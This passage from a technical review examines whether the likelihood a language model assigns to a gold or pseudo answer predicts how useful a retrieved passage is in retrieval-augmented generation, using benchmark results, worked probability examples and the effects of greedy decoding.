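A wrong pseudo-answer can reverse the ranking. Suppose the question is in which city *The Magic Flute* premiered, and the model's pseudo-answer is "Prague". A passage that correctly places the premiere in Vienna ranks lower because it makes "Prague" less probable. A passage about *Don Giovanni*, which did premiere in Prague, may rise to the top. Gold-answer likelihood would avoid this error because it would score the passages by the probability of "Vienna".

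The quality of the pseudo-answers doesn't explain every result. With all 20 passages, Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 29% of the HotpotQA questions it got wrong unaided, yet likelihood ranking improved on the retriever's top five by two points. On FEVER, the model correctly answered 77% of the questions it got wrong unaided, but likelihood ranking did slightly worse than the retriever.

The SpecUBench results therefore cannot show how well the gold-answer version works. When likelihood ranks a useful passage low, the pseudo-answer may be wrong, or the probability of a correct answer may be a poor guide to what the model writes. Using the gold answer would remove the first kind of error, so it might well improve the ranking on MS MARCO. But it could also introduce a new error, because the pseudo-answer is in the model's own words, while the gold answer may use wording the model would rarely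 choose. Since the benchmark already contains gold answers and usefulness labels, repeating the ranking with the gold answers would separate these effects.

The next table shows how much room for improvement remained. It gives Qwen3-8B's percentage accuracy on the three sets for which the study reports every condition. The figures for the top five passages are averages of the two groups in the previous table, weighted by the share of questions the model answered unaided.

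| Passages in the prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 59.2 | 17.5 |
| Top five by retriever | 55.9 | 84.6 | 40.0 |
| Top five by likelihood | 55.8 | 86.2 | 39.9 |
| Top five by verbal ranking | 58.1 | 87.2 | 41.1 |
| All 20 | 58.4 | 87.6 | 42.8 |
| Only the useful ones among the 20 | 74.6 | 94.7 | 66.7 |

On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, ranking by likelihood did no better than the retriever, although far better selections existed within the same 20 passages. The last row is an optimistic upper bound, because the researchers found those passages by checking the model's answers against the gold answers. The selection therefore includes any passage that happened to lead the model to the right answer, regardless of what the passage said.

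Verbal ranking considers all the passages at once, whereas likelihood scores them one by one, which gives verbal ranking an advantage unrelated to asking for a judgement in words. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues had the models select useful passages rather than rank them. They measured the selections by F1, which balances the share of selected passages that are useful against the share of useful passages that are selected. Qwen3-8B scored 54.0 when it was given the whole list and 46.1 when it judged each passage separately, both times with a pseudo-answer. With the passages it had selected separately, its accuracy was 57.35%, below the 58.63% for likelihood ranking. The comparison is rough because the two methods don't keep the same number of passages, but it provides no evidence that asking a model about a single passage works better than computing a likelihood.

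Reasoning before judging passages helped little. When Qwen3-14B judged Natural Questions passages one by one, F1 was 49.7 without reasoning and 49.9 with it. Adding a pseudo-answer raised F1 to 57.9, and using reasoning both to write the pseudo-answer and to judge the passages gave the best result, 58.4. Zhang and colleagues did not test likelihood ranking with reasoning, and their largest model has 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much stronger reasoning models in use at the end of 2026.

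### Useful to one model, useless to another

SpecUBench also tests whether passages useful to one model help another. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the passages labelled as useful to the other models. Every model did best with its own useful passages, usually followed by the passages human annotators chose, and then by those useful to a different model. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B reached 78.6% with its own useful passages, which here included any useful ones among the human-chosen passages, and 67.3% with the full human-chosen set. If the usual order holds here, Qwen3-8B would do more than 11 points worse with another model's passages than with its own.

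The sets of useful passages overlapped more among the Qwen3 models than between them and Llama, and the Qwen3 models did better with each other's passages than with Llama's. So if the generator can't supply token probabilities, a scorer from the same family is a better choice than an unrelated model of similar ability.

The transfer experiment probably overstates how much is lost by using a different scorer, though, because part of the loss comes from how the labels work. Without any passages, Llama 3.1-8B answers many TriviaQA questions that Qwen3-8B cannot. For those questions, Llama's list of useful passages is empty, so Qwen gets none. A likelihood ranking avoids this problem because a scorer can rank passages even for questions it could answer without them.

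Passages transferred much better between models when the models selected them verbally. All four models were most accurate with passages selected by a stronger model, and the weaker ones often did worse with their own selections. Zhang and colleagues conclude that verbal selection finds passages that are useful in general, but misses what a particular model needs. They don't report the same exchange between models for likelihood rankings, so it remains open whether a stronger scorer would make up for being a different model from the generator. *Beyond Relevance* describes the choice as a trade-off, because a score fitted to one model can improve that model's results more but may transfer less well to others.

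Hua, Castellucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics*, isolate differences in how a model reads the same information. For each question, they took ten documents, one of which contained the answer, and made three versions of the set, with that document first, fifth or last. They then chose the version that made a model most confident in its own answer. They measured confidence by the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is low when one token dominates, averaged over the tokens that the documents affected most.

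| Version chosen by | Accuracy of Phi-4 (%) | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| The other model's confidence | 72.5 | 66.3 |
| Chance | 72.9 | 66.0 |

Choosing a version by the model's own confidence gained two to three points over chance, but using the other model's confidence gained almost nothing. Gaps in knowledge cannot explain the difference, because every version contained the same documents. The score here is confidence in a generated answer rather than the likelihood of a gold one, but both depend on the same token probabilities. A likelihood from a different model may therefore still identify which passage contains the answer without indicating how easily the generator will find it.

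### Studies that come closer to the gold answer

Few studies have compared gold-answer likelihood with the correctness of generated answers one passage at a time. *InfoGain-RAG* uses a form of the score but reports the accuracy of the complete system. Dai and colleagues report correlations for SePer, but that score groups answers by meaning.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing test. They define a document's gain as the change in the summed log-probability of the gold answer, and also collect generated answers, which GPT-4o grades. They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on 6,557 TriviaQA questions. Each question came with a document containing the correct answer, a copy in which a language model had replaced that answer with a wrong one, and an unrelated document.

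Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the questions correctly without a document, 89% with the correct one, 36% with the altered one and 58% with the unrelated one. All six models showed the same pattern, although the unrelated document lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by only two points. On average, a correct document raises accuracy and a wrong one lowers it. Liu, Jain and colleagues judge their scores by whether the scores separate the types of document. A score could do this perfectly and still be wrong about many individual answers, because a document's type does not determine whether it is useful. The correct document cannot have been useful to Llama 3 8B on the 71% of questions it already answered correctly. Across the six models, 9% to 19% of answers were still wrong with the correct document, and 30% to 41% were right despite the altered one.

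*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) also measures how much a document raises the log-probability of the gold answer, and divides the rise by the largest rise possible. It tests four models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. With a document containing the answer, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has a reported accuracy of 95.9%, against 91.8% for the 72B version. However, the paper counts an answer as correct if the gold answer's average probability per token is above 0.05, without marking any written answers. At a probability of 0.05 per token, a model would write a three-token answer about once in 8,000 samples. Because the score and the accuracy are both computed from the same probabilities, comparing them cannot show whether either matches what the models write.

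Likelihood can also rise when a document makes no difference to accuracy. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) looked at questions that models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents, so the documents' usefulness was zero. It compared the average log-probability that each model gave its own answer in the two cases. The documents raised this log-probability significantly for all three models tested on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but for none of them on Natural Questions. Such a rise may reflect a real gain in reliability if the model samples its answers, but it has no effect on accuracy under greedy decoding.

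Hua and colleagues tested cases where the documents do change whether the answer is correct. They compared two prompts for each Natural Questions query. Both contained the document with the answer, but one added four random documents and the other added the four that the retriever ranked highest. Exactly one of the two prompts led to a correct answer on 244 questions for Phi-4 and 414 for Qwen2.5-7B. On these questions, choosing between the prompts by the perplexity of the generated answer gave the right prompt 58.6% of the time for Phi-4 and 63.3% for Qwen. Their best measure, based on entropy, reached 66.0% and 68.8%.

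These results are better than chance, but no better than always choosing the prompt with random documents. That rule requires no probabilities and would have been right in 186 of Phi-4's 244 cases (76%) and 321 of Qwen's 414 (78%). The confidence measures had no access to this pattern of successes, so they contain some information, but they miss much of what decides whether an answer is correct.

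*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) likewise found that the perplexity of a generated answer predicts its correctness rather poorly, particularly for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. A small model trained to predict from each passage whether the generator would answer correctly did as well as or better than the other methods tested. Training it requires answers from the generator that have been marked for correctness, which likelihood scoring does not need. Predicting correctness from perplexity, as both of these studies did, is harder than predicting it from gold-answer likelihood would be, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer and only a score that uses the gold answer can detect that.

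Scores that don't use the generator's probability of an answer are not clearly better. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to predict usefulness on 3,610 Natural Questions queries from signals such as the retriever's scores and the similarity between documents. They defined usefulness as the gain in word overlap with the gold answer when Llama 3 8B read the top two documents. None of the five predictors had a rank correlation with usefulness much above 0.20, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the questions. In one example, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the basketball player with the most MVP awards, then got the question wrong after reading a relevant passage that mentioned the record but not the player's name.

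*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) uses a different probability, the chance that the model will attempt an answer instead of abstaining when it reads a passage. This probability depends only on the first token and requires no gold answer. The paper's measure, UDCG, combines it with a judgement of whether the passage is relevant. Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared UDCG with whether answers generated from ten passages were marked correct, using three models and five question sets. The rank correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 and averaged 0.45 for Llama 3.1-8B, the same average as for a traditional measure that uses only the rank of the first relevant passage.

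## Why can the gold answer gain probability while the model still answers wrongly?

Under greedy decoding, a model gives a one-token gold answer only if that answer is more probable than every other answer. Gold-answer likelihood measures only the gold answer's probability. A document can therefore raise this likelihood while a *rival*, meaning any wrong answer the model might write instead, remains more probable, either because the rival started far enough ahead or because it also gained probability.

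The table gives an invented example with one-token answers.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the gold answer | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Probability of all other answers together | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Answer under greedy decoding | Wrong | Right |
| Accuracy when sampling at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% |

Ranking by likelihood puts A first, but greedy decoding gives the right answer only with B. If the model samples at temperature 1, however, A is the better document, so which one is more useful depends on how the generator picks its tokens. Suppose each of the other answers has a probability of 0.05. At a temperature of about 0.7, accuracy is 43% with either document. At 0.5, it is 58% with B and still 43% with A.

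### Above one half, rivals don't matter

Greedy decoding must produce any answer whose whole sequence has a probability above one half. Write *p<sub>t</sub>* for the probability of the gold answer's token at position *t*, given the true tokens before it. No factor in the product exceeds 1, so the product cannot exceed any single factor:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} < p(a^* \mid q, d) = \prod_{t} p_t \le p_t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

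Each gold token therefore has a probability above one half, so it is the most probable token at its position. Greedy decoding picks the gold token at the first position. The model then has the same context as under teacher forcing, so this reasoning also applies to the second token and every later one. If the calculation includes the end token, the output is exactly the gold answer. Otherwise, it begins with the gold answer but may continue.

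The bound holds for the raw probability but not for the per-token average. If an answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.90, their geometric mean is 0.60, but the first token is still less likely than an alternative with probability 0.45.

When the gold answer's probability is below one half, whether the model generates it depends on the probabilities of the competing answers. With Document B, the model answers correctly even though the gold answer has a probability of only 0.30. Greedy decoding also produces a 20-token answer with a probability of 0.7 at every token, even though the answer's total probability is only 0.0008.

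The bound also limits when ranking by likelihood can go wrong. A document that leads to a wrong answer can score higher than one that leads to the right answer only if both scores are at most one half. If the higher score were above one half, greedy decoding would have produced the right answer. Such a reversal also needs at least three possible answers. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a document that leads to the right one has a score above one half, so any document that scores higher also leads to the right answer.

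An experiment in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. It used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and retrieved 100 documents per question. Llama 3 8B answered each question from a single document, either the retriever's top-ranked one or the one with the highest gold-answer likelihood. The figures are percentage accuracies, and PubHealth is a set of health claims to fact-check.

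| Document chosen by | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 49.1 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 58.1 |
| Gold-answer likelihood | 85.1 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 95.6 |

These gains are far larger than those in SpecUBench, where the score used a pseudo-answer. No retriever could choose documents this way for a new question, since the score requires the gold answer, but the result shows that the score can be a strong guide to which document to use. The best of 100 documents probably often raises the gold answer's probability above one half, so no other answer can be more probable. Even so, about 15% of the answers on Natural Questions were wrong. For some of those questions, a document with a lower likelihood may have produced a correct answer, while for others perhaps none of the 100 would have.

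### Losing at the first token

When an answer has more than one token, greedy decoding can miss the gold answer even if that answer is the most probable one overall. Suppose the gold answer is "Charles Darwin", and a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.40 and "Alfred" 0.45 as the first token. After "Charles", it gives "Darwin" 0.95. After "Alfred", it splits its probability equally between "Wallace" and "Russel". "Charles Darwin" then has a total probability of 0.38, and no answer that begins with "Alfred" has more than 0.225. Greedy decoding still starts with "Alfred", because it picks the most probable token at each step.

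Teacher forcing hides this failure because it scores "Darwin" in a context that greedy decoding never reaches. The product of the token probabilities is still correct, since a model sampling at temperature 1 would write "Charles Darwin" 38% of the time. Per-token figures are more misleading. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.35, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, their geometric mean is 0.76, and the gold token is the most probable at three of the four positions. Greedy decoding still gets the first token wrong if another token is more probable there.

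The same problem affects tests of model editing, which changes a stored fact by altering a model's weights. Many of these tests check the model's predicted tokens under teacher forcing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that this overestimates what the model can write, because the test replaces each wrong token with the true one before the next prediction. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) replaced teacher forcing with free generation and kept the rest of the test the same, measured success fell for every editing method, and fell most for the weaker ones. In *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a study of a small model that reads images and text, one edit improved the reading of Arabic handwriting under teacher forcing but lowered the score by 0.012 in generation.

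The first token of an answer is often the hardest to predict because predicting it means choosing between answers. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), drawing on work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, describes how training can make this worse. A model that is always given the true earlier tokens can learn to predict the later ones from them. The early token where the choice is made then receives too little training signal.

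Chang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment*, raise the same objection to choosing documents by likelihood. They label a document helpful if the model answers correctly after reading it. On two sets of questions about images, a reranker trained on these labels beat one trained on likelihood. Teacher forcing can hardly explain the difference, because the answers were "yes", "no" or one of the listed options, which left few earlier tokens to supply. A likelier reason is that their labels change only when the written answer changes, whereas likelihood can rank one document above another even when both lead to a wrong answer.

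### Documents that raise right and wrong answers together

Probabilities sum to 1, so when the gold answer gains probability, some other answers must lose it, but the strongest wrong answer may not be one of them. A passage that names two candidates can make both more likely and everything else less likely.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* gives the example of a question asking who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba. One retrieved passage leads the model to the right answer, Linda Davis, and another leads it to Trisha Yearwood. The table shows invented probabilities for a hypothetical passage that names both singers.

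| | No document | Passage naming both |
|---|---|---|
| Linda Davis (gold answer) | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Trisha Yearwood | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| All other answers | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The passage narrows the likely answers to two names and makes the gold answer more than 17 times as probable. A model sampling at temperature 1 would be right 35% of the time instead of 2%. But the passage doesn't help under greedy decoding, which now gives "Trisha Yearwood".

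The gold answer's probability can also increase many times over and still be too low to change the model's answer. If a document raises it from 0.001 to 0.01 while a wrong answer stays at 0.60, greedy decoding still produces the wrong answer, and accuracy under sampling rises by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet this document has a larger gain in log probability (2.30) than one that raises another question's gold answer from 0.30 to 0.60 (0.69), even though the second document guarantees a correct answer under greedy decoding.

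Making one wrong answer less likely may not help either, because another can take its place. In five of the six tasks in *Edits Without Abilities*, suppressing a wrong token promoted the next wrong one. The paper attributes this to the softmax, which passes the freed probability to the runner-up, and to tokens with similar internal representations moving together. In one task, suppressing about 70 formatting tokens raised the space token's logit (its raw score before the softmax) by 17. These experiments changed the model's weights, but a document that makes one wrong answer less plausible could have a similar effect.

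Competition of this kind would explain why the models tested by Hua and colleagues did better when the document with the answer came with random documents rather than the retriever's top choices. Documents on the same subject are more likely to mention names and dates of the right type, which can become competing answers, though the number and order of documents also matter. Average relevance always gave the random set the lower score, so its correlation with correctness was negative.

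### Evidence from multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test, the wrong answers are known in advance, so researchers can track their probabilities directly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) did this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* to explain why a model's test accuracy is hard to predict from its training compute. They studied five model families on twelve benchmarks, without retrieval.

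Accuracy on such a test comes from the log-likelihood of the correct option in three steps:

$$\log p(a^*) \;\rightarrow\; p(a^*) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{p(a^*)}{\sum_i p(a_i)} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{1}\{a^* \text{ has the highest probability}\}.$$

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely several measures of the model's answer followed training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the correct answer's log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities leaves rank correlations unchanged. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, including the correct one, cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

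The link to compute weakens at the last step partly because a result that can only be right or wrong cannot follow compute as smoothly as a probability does. That doesn't explain the drop at the division step, where the result is still a continuous number. The only new information at that step is the probabilities of the wrong options, so changes in them must cause the drop.

Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-option question on which the correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the three wrong options share the rest equally, at 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. In their data, accuracy was always 1 when the correct option had more than half of the probability assigned to the options, as the one-half bound implies. Below that point, the probability gave little information about whether the model was right.

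Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute increased, plausibly because a model with more knowledge of a subject assigns higher probability to all the sensible answers. But at a given probability for the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. A document on the right subject could also raise the probability of all the sensible answers, though they compared models and did not vary documents.

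Later work found a much closer relation between likelihood and accuracy when accuracy was averaged over a benchmark. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. An S-shaped curve fitted from measures such as the correct answer's log-probability explained more than 95% of the variation in a benchmark's average accuracy. Average accuracy can thus follow likelihood closely even when accuracy on single questions does not. Likelihood was less useful for forecasting the accuracy of larger models. Predicting their likelihood and then converting it to accuracy gave an average relative error of over 6%, against 2% for predicting accuracy directly from compute, because errors in the two stages compounded.

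This result doesn't guarantee that average likelihood can rank two retrievers correctly. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves to models with the same design and training recipe, so the probability of rival answers may have changed gradually along with that of the gold answer. Two retrievers may supply very different distractors, and the one that gives the gold answer a higher average likelihood could also make rival answers more likely.

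Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether measures that include the wrong options predict better. They trained 1,050 models of up to a billion parameters on 25 collections of text, then used the small models to predict which of two collections would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model on ten multiple-choice tests. One measure was the average margin, computed from probabilities.

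For most of the small models, the plain probability of the correct option predicted the winner at least as well as any other measure. On five of the tests, it did better than accuracy or the margin. Accuracy and the margin tended to overtake it only when the small runs used at least a tenth of the full compute. The total probability of all the options also worked well for small models. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much a model has been exposed to a subject. The plain probability may therefore predict well for weak models because it also reflects this exposure, while the margin becomes more informative once models can tell the options apart. A retrieved document could likewise raise the gold answer's likelihood just by introducing the subject.

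### More candidates, smaller margins

In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (September 2026), Lin, Seth and colleagues measured how the margin changes as the number of rivals grows. They gave models a question and a numbered list of candidates, exactly one of them correct, and increased the list from 5 candidates to 160. The tasks included finding the right passage for a HotpotQA question and the right diagnosis for a hospital record from the MIMIC database. Each candidate's score was the log-probability that the model would write its number as the answer.

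The margin shrank steadily as the list grew, and in some cases fell below zero. For Llama 3.1-8B, most of the change came from the correct candidate, whose score fell sharply while the wrong candidates' scores stayed fairly stable. When Lin and colleagues compared probabilities instead of log-probabilities, the correct candidate's probability still fell sharply, but the strongest wrong candidate's probability also rose. Some of this is expected, because the strongest of 159 wrong candidates will tend to score higher than the strongest of four.

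Accuracy fell too. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, a larger sample than the 200 per dataset in the main experiments.

| Model | 5 candidates | 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 95.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.3 | 91.2 |

Several checks support the result. In the main experiments on HotpotQA and MIMIC, the 95% confidence intervals extended at most 7 percentage points either side of the estimate, far less than most of the falls. The pattern also held when scores were divided by answer length. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 160, the margin fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi. Accuracy also fell for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, from 98.5% with 5 diagnoses to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640, where Qwen3-30B was right about 9% of the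 time.

Longer lists also make prompts longer, so Lin and colleagues tested length separately by adding irrelevant text without adding candidates. On HotpotQA, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points for Qwen3-30B to a gain of 6.4 for Phi. On MIMIC, all three models lost between 2.5 and 6.5 points. Length alone therefore had a much smaller effect than extra candidates. But the control is incomplete, because the longest filler had 7,520 tokens, about half the length of a HotpotQA prompt with 160 candidates. In another test, making the wrong candidates wordier did not consistently reproduce the drop in accuracy seen with longer lists.

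Part of the failure comes from how the model compares the candidates. Splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners in later rounds raised Llama's accuracy with 160 candidates by about 20 points on both tasks. Combining answers over several shuffled orders of the list raised it by about as much. Both methods also kept the margin larger.

The study's models chose from a list in the prompt, while a generator in a RAG system usually has no list. The closest parallel is one or more documents that mention many people, places or dates of the right type. The gold answer could then stop being the most probable answer even if no single alternative is especially convincing.

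### Can the margin repair the score?

In the opening example, the margin is −0.05 with document A and 0.10 with document B, so ranking by margin puts B first. For one-token answers, greedy decoding is right exactly when the margin is positive. Computing the margin requires no extra forward pass, because the pass that gives the gold answer's probability also gives the probability of every other token.

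For longer answers, the margin between complete answers is not enough. "Charles Darwin" had a total probability of 0.38 and its strongest rival 0.225, which gives a margin of 0.155, and greedy decoding still began with "Alfred". A margin at each token avoids this problem:

$$m = \min_t \left[\, p(a_t \mid q, d, a_{<t}) - \max_{v \ne a_t} p(v \mid q, d, a_{<t}) \right].$$

Here *v* stands for any other token. If *m* is positive, the gold token leads at every position and greedy decoding writes the gold answer. If *m* is negative, greedy decoding departs from the gold answer at some position. In the "Alfred" example, *m* is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. One teacher-forced pass gives all the numbers needed to compute *m*, as it does for the yes-or-no check in Biderman and colleagues' software. This version counts any departure from the gold wording as an error, even when the model gives a correct answer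 in other words.

Calculating a margin between complete answers requires a list of wrong answers and a probability for each. A multiple-choice question comes with that list, but free answering allows too many possible answers to score them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences of just three tokens. Researchers have to choose which wrong answers to score, and a positive margin means only that the gold answer is more probable than those.

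One method compares the gold answer with answers of the same type borrowed from other questions. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* used five such wrong answers per question. Before any training on facts about places, Qwen3-4B scored the gold answer above the wrong one in 71% of pairs, but wrote the gold answer exactly only 8% of the time. With coded labels in place of the real names, the figures were 58% and 2%. If the comparisons were independent, a 71% success rate per pair would put the gold answer above all five wrong answers on only 18% of questions. Some of the remaining gap between 18% and 8% may come from answers in a different format. Borrowed answers are also a weak test, since nothing suggests that the model would have written them.

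Sampling from the model gives more realistic rival answers, but the list may still be incomplete. In *Inside-Out*, the gold answer was missing from the model's sampled answers in 64% of cases on average, and the researchers had to add it. Sampling is less likely to miss a high-probability rival, since an answer with a probability of 0.20 has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples. But the greedy-decoded answer can have a much lower total probability if several of its tokens are each only slightly more probable than the next-best token. If its total probability were 0.05, it would be missing from 20 samples 36% of the time.

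The list of competing answers also has to change with the document, because a passage can introduce a name that the model would never have produced without it. Drawing 20 samples for each of 20 documents requires 400 generated answers per question, whereas the plain likelihood needs 20 forward passes. Running greedy decoding once per document finds the answer that the generator would actually write. But a grader can then check that answer directly, so the margin adds only how close the model came to switching between the gold answer and a wrong one.

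## What if the correct answer comes in other words or after reasoning?

A useful document can also get a low score, because the gold-answer likelihood measures only the probability of one exact string directly after the prompt. The model may word the same answer differently, put it in a full sentence, or reach it only after writing out its reasoning. It then answers correctly even though the gold wording has little probability at that position.

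### Synonyms share the probability

The accepted wordings of an answer share its probability, so they compete with one another. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is which North American nation is the most populous. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the correct option reads "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because "Canada" is a much more common string.

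Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt, a normalization that Gu and colleagues later tested. With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA but lowered it from 74% to 63% on the easier ARC questions. It doesn't change how documents rank for a given question, because the divisor is the same for every document.

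Documents can cause a different problem by changing which wording the model prefers. In this invented example, the gold answer is "USA". Document A uses "the United States" throughout, while document B uses "USA" but has less information about population.

| | No document | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "USA" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Probability of other correct wordings | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
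| Probability of wrong answers | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy when sampling at temperature 1 | 65% | 95% | 70% |

Document A raises accuracy by 30 points and document B by 5. But gold-answer likelihood ranks B above A and scores A as harmful, because "USA" is less probable with A than with no document.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition as the probability of an answer's synonyms that the test leaves out. If *G* is the set of all correct wordings, the amount missing from a document's score is

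$$P(G \mid q, d) - p(a^* \mid q, d).$$

This is 0.85 for document A and 0.15 for document B. If it were the same for both, the ranking would be right. The paper also states that synonyms cannot change the result of a multiple-choice test if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. Similarly, the lower-scoring of two documents can be better only if the probability it leaves to strings other than the gold answer is larger than the gap between the scores. Here the gap is 0.45 and document A leaves 0.90, so the ranking could be wrong.

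Adding up the probabilities of several accepted wordings reduces the problem, but a list of wordings is rarely complete. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, give the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which a model may write as "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". They had a language model judge whether answers matched, because text-matching rules missed some correct matches and accepted some false ones.

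*RLPR* (2025), a method for training models on reference answers, instead changes how the token probabilities are combined. It uses their ordinary mean because the geometric mean was too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms. If the four tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.29 and the ordinary mean is 0.68. The higher score is fairer if the improbable token is just an unusual synonym. But if that token is the year the question asks for, 0.68 is misleadingly high, because the model would almost never generate that year.

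### Full sentences and long reference answers

A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris" (examples from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*). Scoring "Paris" directly after the question covers only the first reply.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and hold a conversation, can make one opening almost certain. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced the model to start with one of the less likely tokens, it still solved the problems about as often. An opening's probability therefore reflected how the model usually starts much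 more than its chance of leading to a correct answer. The version without instruction tuning spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70% with the top-ranked token to 55% with the twentieth.

*My Answer is C* (2024) found that in older instruction-tuned models, the multiple-choice option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer the model wrote.

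Asking for a short answer only partly solves this. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give the final answer without any working. The replies still ran past 16 tokens on 43% of the GSM8K questions. Even under a strict ban on showing working, about a third of the replies were that long. When asked to box its answer, a larger Qwen model wrote the right kind of answer but left out the box in 81% of its direct GSM8K replies. Scoring the boxed gold answer would underrate such a model.

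A more reliable method is to write the start of the model's reply, for example "The answer is", and score the gold answer immediately after it. Ariel and colleagues did something similar when they opened the answer box themselves and stopped the model a few words later. Average accuracy then stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under six wordings of the request, whereas without the forced opening it varied with how often the models wrote long replies. But if the generator later starts its own replies, the score is still for a reply it might not give.

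Reference answers several sentences long add another problem, because most of their tokens contain no fact that a document could supply. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning a model wrote before such an answer appreciably changed the probability of only about 2–3% of the answer's tokens. Very improbable tokens, usually mismatches of style or format, caused large swings in the log-probability.

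In a 100-token answer, a document might raise the probability of two factual tokens from 0.1 to 0.8 each, which adds 4.2 to the summed log-probability. If the document also lowers the log-probability of one stylistic token from −4 to −9, the sum ends up lower than it was without the document, even though that token's probability has fallen by less than 0.02.

Xu and colleagues found a case of this in a task where a model had to revise a paragraph. The plain sum was higher for reasoning that gave up on the task than for reasoning that mostly solved it, because the better reasoning made the token "2" less likely. Their solution gives more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between pieces of reasoning. Weighting tokens by how much their probability varies between documents could also work, but they didn't test this.

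*The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 500 long solutions to reasoning problems. Connecting phrases and other filler made up 42% of the average log-probability score, nearly as much as the mathematics and reasoning steps together (44%). *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures the quality of long written answers directly because their likelihood is hard to define.

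### When the model reasons first

When a model writes a *chain of thought*, or passage of reasoning, before its answer, the relevant probability is an average over every chain *z* that it might write:

$$p_{\text{CoT}}(a^* \mid q, d) = \sum_z p(z \mid q, d)\, p(a^* \mid q, d, z).$$

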